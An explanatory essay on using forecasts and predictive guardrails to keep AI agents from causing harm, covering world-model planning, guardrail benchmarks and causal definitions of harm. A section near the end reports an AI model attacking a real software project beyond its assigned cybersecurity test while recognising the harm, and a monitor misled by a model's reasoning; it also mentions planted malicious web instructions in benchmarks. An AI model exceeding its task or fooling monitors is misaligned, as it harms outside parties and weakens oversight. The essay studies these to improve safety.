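Suppose the agent can clear a folder by erasing the files at once or by moving them to a holding area that the server empties after 30 days. Either way, there is a 0.3% chance that it removes a database that is still needed. If the files are in the holding area, the programs that need the database fail while the files can still be recovered, and staff restore them nine times in ten.

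| | Erase at once | Holding area |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that a loss starts | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Share of these losses that staff stop | none | 90% |
| Odds of permanent loss | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Expected loss | $150 | $15 |
| Expected value of the clean-up | $50 | $185 |

An agent that knows only the odds of a loss starting has no reason to prefer one method over the other. A trajectory forecast would show the difference, because it includes the 30 days and the failing programs.

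Someone who defends deciding by the odds can reply that the agent estimated the odds of the wrong event. If the harm event is a loss that nobody corrects in time, the odds are 0.3% and 0.03%, and the formula gives the right answer again. The harm event in the file example is already of this kind, since it is a permanent loss.

The reply is correct, but the redefined event is harder to estimate. The 0.03% depends on how fast the loss unfolds, whether it causes visible trouble before it is final, whether anyone is watching and whether the repair works. Much of this depends on what people will do. The company can still get the number without simulating anything if it has records of clean-ups under the same arrangements, but those records become misleading when the arrangements change. If half the staff are on holiday and the rest catch only five losses in ten, the odds of permanent loss rise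 to 0.15% and the expected loss to $75, although the folder and the deletion are the same as before.

The redefined odds also aren't enough to decide how staff should step in. To set how often staff check the holding area, for example, the company needs either a forecast of how a loss unfolds or separate odds for each checking schedule.

### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a DeepMind program, is the best-known evidence that an agent can plan well without predicting what it will see. It plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, and it also learned to play Atari video games. It looks ahead using a model that learns to predict rewards, the moves MuZero's own search will favour, and how well the game will go from there. The model doesn't have to predict the next board position or screen image. Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this training pushes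 the model towards proper value equivalence for MuZero's current policy.

That covers only one policy, but good planning is guaranteed only if all deterministic policies are covered. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how much this matters. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

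The predictions were almost perfect over very short horizons. The errors grew as the sequences got longer, even for the policy that had supplied the training data, so the models were not truly value equivalent for that policy. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, predictions by models from early in training were far off for the better policies the same agent learned later.

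This limits what the agent can discover by planning. MuZero normally uses a learned policy to guide its search towards promising actions. Without this guidance, search with the learned model failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout, and on the pole task it did much worse than search with a perfect model. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions the model can evaluate accurately.

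A guardrail trained on an agent's logs is likely to have the same problem, because the agent rarely takes the actions the guardrail most needs to judge.

### Accurate predictions and poor plans

MuZero's success doesn't show whether training the model to predict states would have worked just as well. Hu and Xu made that comparison in VPFlow. Their standard model predicts how close the agent will be to its goal after a series of actions, and its internal representation of the next state doesn't have to match the real one. Across 17 datasets of simulated movement and object handling, VPFlow reached its goals 63% of the time, compared with 33% for the best of five methods that use no world model. When the agent had only images to work from, the rates were 38% and 28%.

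They then trained the same model to predict the next internal state instead. On the four datasets they examined, this made its state predictions between ten and a hundred million times more accurate, but its success rate did not improve on any of them. On one it fell from 78% to 28%, and on another from 79% to zero.

The drop to zero happened because the model learned to represent different states in almost the same way, which made the next state trivial to predict and the representation useless. Other systems that predict states have safeguards against this fault, but the version in this comparison had none. The result is good evidence that a low prediction error does not guarantee good plans, but weaker evidence that predicting states is a bad approach.

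Like MuZero, VPFlow had difficulty with unfamiliar actions. Its average success rate across all 30 datasets was 28% with no search but fell to 10% when the planner searched freely over actions. Keeping the search close to the kinds of action in the recorded data raised success to 52%.

LeWorldModel, which also predicts its own next internal state, does have a safeguard against the fault. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) independently rebuilt the system and tested three versions on its simplest task, in which a dot has to travel through two rooms joined by a door. In this table, an error of 1 is as bad as assuming that nothing moves. Near goals are 25 frames ahead in a recorded run, and far goals are 100.

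| Version | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

For near goals, planning was better with models that predicted a single step more accurately, but the least accurate of the three models was by far the best at reaching far goals. The other two tended to overshoot. With 50 steps, they finished farther from the far goals, on average, than an agent that moved at random. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may make the planner more likely to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this.

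The experiment was small, with one training run per version and 50 attempts for each figure. The early version also used a single past frame while the other two used three, so the better predictions may not have caused the worse plans. Still, picking a model by its one-step error would have meant choosing one that reached 26% of the far goals over one that reached 80%.

### Trajectory accuracy in automated driving

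There is more evidence from self-driving cars, because they have to predict where other road users will go. Researchers usually test these predictions on recorded traffic and score them by the distance between the predicted path and the real one.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested ten prediction methods with two planners in simulated traffic. How safely, quickly and smoothly the car drove correlated strongly with prediction accuracy measured during the drives, but not with accuracy on recorded traffic. Predictions affect how the car drives, and other drivers respond to it, creating situations that the recordings don't contain. The predictor's speed also mattered, because an accurate prediction can arrive too late to be useful.

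*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for self-driving systems that had been tested both on recordings and in interactive simulations. For seven systems, the rank correlation between the planned path's distance from the human driver's path and the driving score was −0.36. A correlation of −1 would mean that smaller distances always went with better driving, and −0.36 is too weak to rule out chance with so few systems. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), one reason for the weak link is that such distance measures often penalise valid alternatives. If the human overtook a parked van early and the car plans to overtake it a little later, the car is given a large error even though its manoeuvre is safe.

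A different score did much better. It is based on whether the planned path would cause a collision or leave the road, and on how much progress the car would make. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with driving performance was 0.90. This score is close to the premise about utility because it consists mostly of a benefit and a few harm events. However, the sample was small, and the systems differed in their sensors and training data as well as their planning.

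Including the benefit was essential. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, while the collision score alone had only 0.45, perhaps because all eight systems avoided nearly every collision on the recordings. SafeDrive had the best safety scores but came fifth in the simulations, where it lost points for driving too slowly.

Estimates of the harm an action would cause can also mislead if they ignore how others will react to it. *iPad* (2025), a paper on a driving system of that name, compared 20 versions of the system saved during training. Versions with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in simulation. The paper suggests this happened because the scoring assumed other vehicles would follow their recorded paths whatever the car did, while real drivers react.

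Some evidence also favours predicting trajectories accurately. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the self-driving company Waymo that, within one family of models, those with lower prediction error had fewer driving failures. This relationship did not hold across models of different designs.

Whether better forecasts help also depends on how the planner can use them. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) combined several predictors with two planners in 50 difficult traffic scenes, where the other road users replayed their recorded movements. When the planner used only the most likely path of each road user, the best learned predictors and a crude method that extrapolates from current motion both scored 0.697 out of 1. The other planner prepared for several possible futures with plans that all began with the same moves, so the car could see what the others did before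 committing to one plan. With this planner, the learned predictors scored between 0.79 and 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the crude method and 0.88 for perfect foresight.

Extra accuracy still had limited value. A predictor with 86% fewer parameters than the full version was slightly less accurate on recorded traffic, but with the more flexible planner it scored 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the full version. Planning for several possible futures helped more than predicting the actual one more accurately.

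## What happens when AI agents look ahead before acting

Researchers have also tested whether looking ahead makes software agents safer. Most of these tests add a predictive guardrail to an existing agent. The agent proposes an action, and a world model predicts its consequences. The guardrail checks the prediction against a set of safety rules, then either lets the agent go ahead or requires it to propose another action.

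Suppose the file agent proposes to delete a folder called "billing_old". The world model predicts that the deletion will immediately free 40 gigabytes, but that a program may later fail because its data is gone. The company's rules forbid deleting data that a live program might need, so the guardrail blocks the command, gives the agent the reason and suggests moving the folder to the holding area. The agent proposes the move, and the guardrail checks and approves it before anything on the server changes.

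### Describing the consequences in words

SafePred, a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, uses a general-purpose large language model as its world model. The model receives the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the safety rules, and the agent's plan and most recent steps. It predicts what the action will change on the screen in the short term and whether, in the long term, the action will move the task forward, create an obstacle that is hard to undo or lead the agent away from its goal.

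The model doesn't simulate the steps in between. The *SafePred* paper argues that long rollouts are unreliable for this purpose because at any step the environment can change or an attacker can insert instructions.

The model then lists the rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and revises both its plan and its next action. In one case, an agent that had to run a script with administrator rights was about to enter a placeholder password. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person.

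The score reflects how serious the predicted violations are, not how likely they are. Two deletions, one with a 0.2% chance of losing a database and the other with a 20% chance, would get the same score if the model listed the same rule violations for both.

The developers tested SafePred on two benchmarks with an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first, OS-Harm, has 150 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and they used the 100 that involve planted malicious instructions or the agent's own misbehaviour. The second, WASP, tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted in web pages. HarmonyGuard, the strongest competing method on most measures, judges each action without looking ahead.

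| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed and tripled the running time, to about the same as HarmonyGuard's.

These results are good, but they are weak evidence about delayed harm, which is the main reason for looking ahead. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them without any guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, but that is the rate for all 100. Its other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 without a guardrail. Most of the improvement therefore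 came on tasks with immediate risks, and the developers say that current benchmarks represent delayed or cumulative harm poorly.

### Tracking risk in a compressed state

DreamGuard summarizes the agent's run so far as a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates after each step. When the agent proposes an action, a small neural network predicts what the list would be afterwards, without describing the future in words. Two other networks each turn that prediction into a risk score.

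The first score estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately. The second estimates whether the run is heading towards harm. The second score's training target is 1 for a harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before the harm, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 for earlier steps. The score therefore combines how likely the harm is with how soon it would come, like the score of a safety critic that discounts later harms.

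DreamGuard blocks the action if the first score is high. If only the combined score is high, it puts the action on hold. Because the summary never gets longer, a check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred on the same benchmarks.

The developers trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which harmless-looking steps build up to a violation. On runs kept out of training, it intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps early, and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. The test set was probably small, since all the detection and false-alarm rates for this benchmark are multiples of 1/27. On three other benchmarks, where most harms are immediate, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones.

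In one experiment, the developers isolated the effect of prediction by scoring the current summary instead of the predicted one. False alarms on one benchmark rose from 9.8% to 25.4%, while the share of unsafe runs caught hardly changed, so looking one step ahead helped mainly by letting more safe runs continue.

The developers also ran 100 cases with a live agent and simulated tools:

| Guardrail | Unsafe cases handled safely (of 48) | Harmless tasks completed (of 52) |
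|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| TS-Guard, which doesn't look ahead | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

DreamGuard did best, but it beat TS-Guard by only three cases. SafePred did much worse than in its own paper, and worse still on recorded runs, where it caught 37% of the unsafe SafetyDrift runs and raised false alarms on 44% of the safe ones. Recorded runs are a poor test of SafePred because the agent cannot act on its advice, and the two papers also used different agents and tasks. The comparison can't show which way of representing the future is better, since DreamGuard and SafePred also differ in size, training and what they do after a warning (DreamGuard can stop an action but not suggest a safer one).

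### Optional and compulsory predictions

Zhao and colleagues kept the prediction method the same and varied how much the agent had to rely on it across three arrangements. In the first, the agent acted without any outside prediction. In the second, it could consult a world model before acting but was free to ignore its prediction. In the third, a guardrail blocked any proposal that the world model rated too risky, and the agent had to revise it.

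Each of four language models served as both the agent and its own world model. The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of office work such as filing reports and handling complaints. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, data or the flow of information. Each cell in this table shows the safety score followed by the task completion score, also out of 100.

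| Agent | No prediction | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Compulsory checks raised the safety scores of all four agents by between 3 and 10 points. Three of them completed less of their work, and GLM's completion score fell by more than 8 points. Optional predictions made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Qwen's safety score ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three sets of runs without predictions.

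The other environment, IS-Bench, simulates household tasks such as cleaning a fan. Here the first number is the percentage of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks, and the second is the percentage in which it completed the task, whether or not it passed the checks.

| Agent | No prediction | Optional | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
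| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

The four agents completed most of the tasks, but usually not safely. Compulsory checks clearly helped only Gemini, and made safe completion slightly or considerably rarer for the other three.

The checks raised the average use of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, from about 135,000 per task to 850,000 in the digital tasks, or 6.3 times as many. In the household tasks, token use roughly tripled.

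Optional predictions failed partly because the agents seldom used them. Agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of runs in the digital tasks, and GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it in the household tasks. When agents in the digital tasks consulted it, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one at most 20% of the time.

The trade-off remained when a different world model made the predictions. With Qwen as the agent and either Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the world model, compulsory checks raised the safety score by 3 or 4 points and lowered completion by 1 or 2.

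### Predicting risk several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues used recorded runs to test how well seven models could predict whether a particular action would break a rule. The action was either the one the agent had just proposed or a later one, up to the sixth in the digital tasks and the third in the household tasks. For later actions, the model had to predict both what the agent would do and what would result.

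Most actions are harmless, so a predictor can be accurate and still miss the risky ones. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones. Recall, the share of risky actions that the predictor flags, is the more useful measure. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action, while accuracy stayed fairly steady.

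The decline was uneven. In the household tasks, some models' recall partly recovered at the later steps. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate the environments agents work in, kept fairly stable recall in the digital tasks when it judged the risk directly.

Neither direct judgement nor step-by-step prediction was better overall, and the ranking depended on the model, the measure and how far ahead the model had to look. The most detailed findings are for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital tasks. For the proposed action, direct judgement with the full safety rules had the best accuracy and recall of the four set-ups tested. For the sixth action, step-by-step prediction was more accurate overall, but direct judgement caught more of the risky actions and was better at identifying which rule they would break.

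We would expect that last result if errors build up along a rollout, but it comes from a single model. The live tests used only direct predictions, so they cannot show whether forecasting the intermediate steps would have made the agents safer.

Each prediction also covered only one action, such as the fourth from now. The file company needs to know whether any action in the next 90 days will make it lose the database, and correctly predicting that the fourth deletion is safe doesn't rule out a loss at the fifth.

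### Scrambled and reversed predictions

If the predictions make an agent safer, spoiling them should make it less safe. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the digital tasks by altering the feedback from the compulsory guardrail. These are the scores for Qwen:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
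| Predictions reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result of trying the action in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When given irrelevant text, the agent might read only that its workspace contained several folders. Its safety score still rose, but it completed less of its work. The researchers conclude that an agent can become safer without making proper use of a prediction's content. However, they left the world model's verdict unchanged in this test, so the guardrail still had a real risk judgement to act on. The result therefore shows only that the agent could score high on safety without the explanation, and it may still have needed the verdict. Among the other agents, GLM's safety score also rose with irrelevant text, while Gemini's fell.

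Reversing the predictions made the guardrail block actions that the world model had rated safe and allow those it had rated risky. Qwen then got its highest safety score, 90.1, but only 13.7 for completion. Gemini got 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score. A file agent that never deleted anything, for example, would avoid losing a database but would also fail to save the company $200.

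In the last test, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and showed the agent the actual result. For Qwen and GLM, this was no safer than using normal predictions. For Gemini, it raised the safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Better predictions of the next step would probably help Gemini but might do little for the other two. All three agents still broke rules, and even a perfect test of one action doesn't check for risks that come later.

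### From a risk estimate to a safe action

In several of the recorded runs, a risk estimate did not lead to a safe action. In one, an agent about to submit a compliance report consulted the world model because the filing was irreversible. The world model estimated zero risk, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a violation of a data-access rule.

In another run, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger was the same, and the world model's output still described the strip as live, but this time the model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

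A model can also recognise a danger when asked about it but ignore it while working. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by people unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 test runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

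In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's notes indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. For each version of the notes, they let the model continue its task and separately asked it whether the attack would do harm.

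After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the notes also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

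The size of this gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models' answers clearly did not match their actions. All the tests were cybersecurity challenges in simulated environments, so they may not show how often this happens in ordinary work.

One possible explanation is that the models often didn't consider, while they were working, whether they could harm real people or systems. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about such harm. In other cases, Mythos 5 argued that its target was part of the simulation, on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues judged invalid.

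A separate guardrail can check every action for potential harm beforehand, even if the agent hasn't considered it. But the guardrail can make mistakes if it relies on the agent's own account. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident at Anthropic, in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. If the file agent writes that a folder contains only test data, the guardrail should check the folder's contents.

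## Which probability of harm a decision needs

Before the agent deletes a folder, a guardrail may estimate how likely the company is to lose a database for good. That probability depends on whether it describes past deletions or this one, what would happen if the agent left the folder alone, and what the agent does afterwards, so its definition needs to specify all three.

### Past cases and the case at hand

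In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one model, made of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to send them home would have withheld the intensive care that kept their risk low.

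The project's neural networks were more accurate and had surely learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting them. The researchers judged them too risky and chose logistic regression, a simpler model whose weight for asthma they could find and change. An accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It ranked the test patients by risk better than four alternatives, but it too treated asthma as lowering risk.

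The frequency in such records is a conditional probability. To calculate it, take only the cases in which someone chose action *a*, and find the share that ended in harm:

P(*H* given *a*) = P(*a* and *H*) / P(*a*)

A decision needs the probability of harm under an intervention. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the standard definition of an intervention, which starts from a causal model, where a rule sets each variable from its causes and chance. Normally the action has a rule too, such as "doctors admit patients with asthma". The intervention do(*a*) replaces that rule with "the action is *a*" and leaves every other rule unchanged. P(*H* given do(*a*)) is the probability of harm in the altered model.

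Suppose 10,000 folders look alike to the file agent, but 1,000 of them belong to the billing team. Suppose also that employees recognised most of the billing folders and stopped nine in ten attempts to delete them.

| Folders | Number | Odds of loss if deleted | Deleted so far | Losses so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| Billing team's | 1,000 | 5% | 100 | 5 |

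The records contain 14 losses in 9,100 deletions, or 0.15%, which makes a clean-up worth about $123. If the agent now works alone and deletes whatever looks like this, the billing folders will cause ten times as many losses. The expected loss rate will rise to 0.59%, and each clean-up will cost the company $95 on average.

The two probabilities differ only in how they weight the types of folder, *z*:

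P(*H* given *a*) = the sum of P(*H* given *a* and *z*) × P(*z* given *a*)

P(*H* given do(*a*)) = the sum of P(*H* given *a* and *z*) × P(*z*)

Billing folders make up 1.1% of past deletions but 10% of all folders. The second formula is valid only if *z* includes everything that influenced both the choice and the loss. If the employees relied on memory and nobody recorded which folders were the billing team's, the company cannot recover the 0.59% from its records. It could get the number by choosing at random which folders to delete, because the choice would then not depend on the folder. Caruana and colleagues note that such experiments on patients are usually unethical, but the company could run one on copies of its servers.

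Sometimes the conditional probability is the right one to use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired pneumonia model suits health insurers, who want to know what happens to patients under the usual care. Similarly, 0.15% is correct for a company whose employees will keep stopping deletions.

Knowing that the asthma pattern is misleading also doesn't reveal the correct probability. The project's doctors thought that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble earlier and seek help sooner, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. If so, they would keep part of their advantage even if the hospital sent them home. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Both repairs rely on medical judgement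 because the data don't contain the correct probability.

### The risk of doing nothing

So far we have assumed that leaving a folder alone carries no risk. Now suppose the disks are almost full, and a full disk can corrupt the database. The odds of permanent loss are 1.1% if the agent clears the folder and 0.9% if it does nothing. Clearing the folder therefore adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, which costs $100 on average. The clean-up is worth $200, so it is still $100 better than refusing.

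A guardrail with a threshold of 1% would block the clean-up and leave the company with a risk almost as large. A guardrail can avoid this by testing the excess, as the one that Bengio and colleagues propose does by comparing each action with abstaining. But that comparison can also mislead if there is a better option. Here, staff could add a disk for $150, which would cut the odds of loss to 0.1%:

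| Option | Odds of loss | Other gain or cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9% | none | −$450 |
| Clear the folder | 1.1% | +$200 | −$350 |
| Add a disk | 0.1% | −$150 | −$200 |

Clearing the folder is better than doing nothing, but adding a disk is better than both. An agent that picks the option with the highest expected value doesn't need a baseline, because subtracting the same amount from every option's value doesn't change the ranking. It only has to include doing nothing as an option with its own risk. A threshold on excess risk does need a baseline, which the agent may be able to influence. If the agent filled the disks last week, doing nothing is now dangerous, and almost anything it proposes will look safe by comparison.

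### Losses caused and losses prevented

An excess of 0.2 points is a difference between two averages, so it could mean that the clean-up causes a loss in 0.2% of cases and prevents none, or that it causes a loss in 1.1% of cases and prevents a different loss in 0.9%. The company loses the same number of databases in both cases, but some people would object more strongly to the second case, where the agent destroys many databases and saves nearly as many others.

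Richens and colleagues make this distinction precise with a medical example. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% with either treatment, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

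They define harm by comparison with a default action, here no treatment. The harm to each patient is how much better off the patient would have been under the default, or zero if the patient would have been no better off. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone it fails to save would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so it harms 10%. The benefit, defined the same way in reverse, is 30% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 30 points for each, which equals the improvement in survival over no treatment.

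In *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the same treatments get different numbers:

| | Survive | Harmed, by Richens and colleagues' definition | Harmed, by Beckers and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues say that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below some default level of well-being, when an alternative could have led to a better one. They consider all the alternatives together, so they also compare treatment 1 with treatment 2. Treatment 2 would have cured four in five of the 20% who die under treatment 1, so the probability of harm from treatment 1 is 16%.

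The 20% for treatment 2 includes patients whom the disease would have killed anyway. Someone might count them because an action can cause a loss that would have happened without it. If an agent deletes a database on Monday, it has destroyed the database, even if a disk failure would have done so on Tuesday. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) handles such cases by holding some actual facts fixed while changing the action. Here, the fixed fact is that the disk failure did not destroy the database, because the database was already gone. With that fact held fixed, the database would have survived without the deletion, so the deletion caused the loss.

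Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving out the deletion's effect on what the disk failure destroys. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom to choose which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition of harm is too broad. In one of their examples, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sniper would have shot whether or not the officer tried. Under the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier.

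Both definitions also require someone to choose a default. A waiter who gets no tip has lost something in a country where tips are normal, but perhaps not elsewhere. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it makes clear what people disagree about. It also means that data on outcomes alone isn't enough to determine how much harm an action does.

Neither definition matters to an agent that simply maximises expected value, but they do matter if the company gives extra weight to losses the agent causes. If the company adds a $25,000 penalty for each one, the clean-up is worth $50 more than refusing when it causes a loss 0.2% of the time and prevents none, but $175 less when it causes one 1.1% of the time and prevents one 0.9% of the time. The odds of loss under each action are the same in both cases, so the agent needs a causal model of how losses come about to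 tell them apart. The premise that utility depends only on which harm events happen no longer holds, because this company also cares about what would have happened otherwise.

Penalising harm can change which option is chosen. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on clinical trials. Compared with the dose that relieved symptoms most, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies the idea to software that advises experts. Its method counts harm only when an expert would have been right alone but is wrong when using the software, and it keeps average harm below a limit that the user sets.

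### What the agent does next

Even the probability under an intervention is incomplete if the agent will act again. In the earlier worked chain, the job had a 1.12% chance of ending in permanent loss, mainly because the agent sometimes switched off the backups and then had a 20% chance of losing the data at its next step.

Now suppose a more careful agent takes over. Whenever the backups are off, it returns to normal running with probability 0.99 and loses the data with probability 0.01. Everything else stays the same, including the 5% chance of switching the backups off. The two equations for the odds of eventual loss, *p* from normal running and *q* with the backups off, become

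*p* = 0.001 + 0.05*q*

*q* = 0.01 + 0.99*p*

Substituting for *q* gives *p* = 0.0015 / 0.9505, or about 0.16%. The job was losing the company $358 on average and now earns it about $121. The first step is as risky as before, and the whole difference comes from what the agent does after a mistake.

The full expression is therefore P(*H* given do(*a*), then π), where π is the policy the agent will follow afterwards. A guardrail will underestimate the odds of harm if it assumes the agent will behave perfectly later. If it relies on records of a clumsier agent, it will overestimate them and may block useful work. The guardrail is also part of the policy, because it makes the present step safer by blocking dangerous steps later. Removing it because the odds look low would raise them again.

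### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's later behaviour also matters, and it may depend on the forecast itself. Suppose deleting a folder has a 4% chance of causing a loss if nobody checks its backup first, and a 0.2% chance if someone does. Staff check every folder that the agent rates above 1%. Any forecast above 1% then makes the chance 0.2%, and any other forecast makes it 4%, so no forecast the agent announces can be correct.

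Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. A low risk estimate for pneumonia patients with asthma could defeat itself, because doctors would send them home and more of them would die. A high risk estimate can fulfil itself. If an employment service predicts that someone will stay unemployed and gives the training place to someone else, the prediction becomes more likely to come true. Zezulka and Genin consider the self-fulfilling kind more insidious, because a prediction that comes true looks like evidence that nothing could have changed the outcome.

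One response is to look for a forecast that will come true after people react to it. There may be none, as in the folder example, or there may be several, some much worse than others. Bengio and colleagues' predictor would treat the release of a forecast as an intervention and estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. If several forecasts would come true, separate software would choose among them by criteria that people can audit. If none would, the software could choose one that comes close. For the folder, that would be a figure just above 1%, which would prompt the check and miss the resulting odds by about 0.8 percentage points.

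Another response is to announce whatever number leads to the best result. Zezulka and Genin object that such a number no longer informs people who disagree about the goal, because it was chosen to serve somebody's goal. They recommend predicting the outcome under each available action instead. The agent would tell staff that the odds are 4% without a check and 0.2% with one. Both numbers stay true whatever the staff decide, and managers can use them whether or not they think checking is a waste of time.

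### Dropout predictions in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department ran a large, unplanned test of whether predictions help. From 2012 to 2023, its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each student in the middle grades to estimate that student's chance of finishing high school on time. The system labelled students low, moderate or high risk, and the department advised schools to attend to the high-risk students first.

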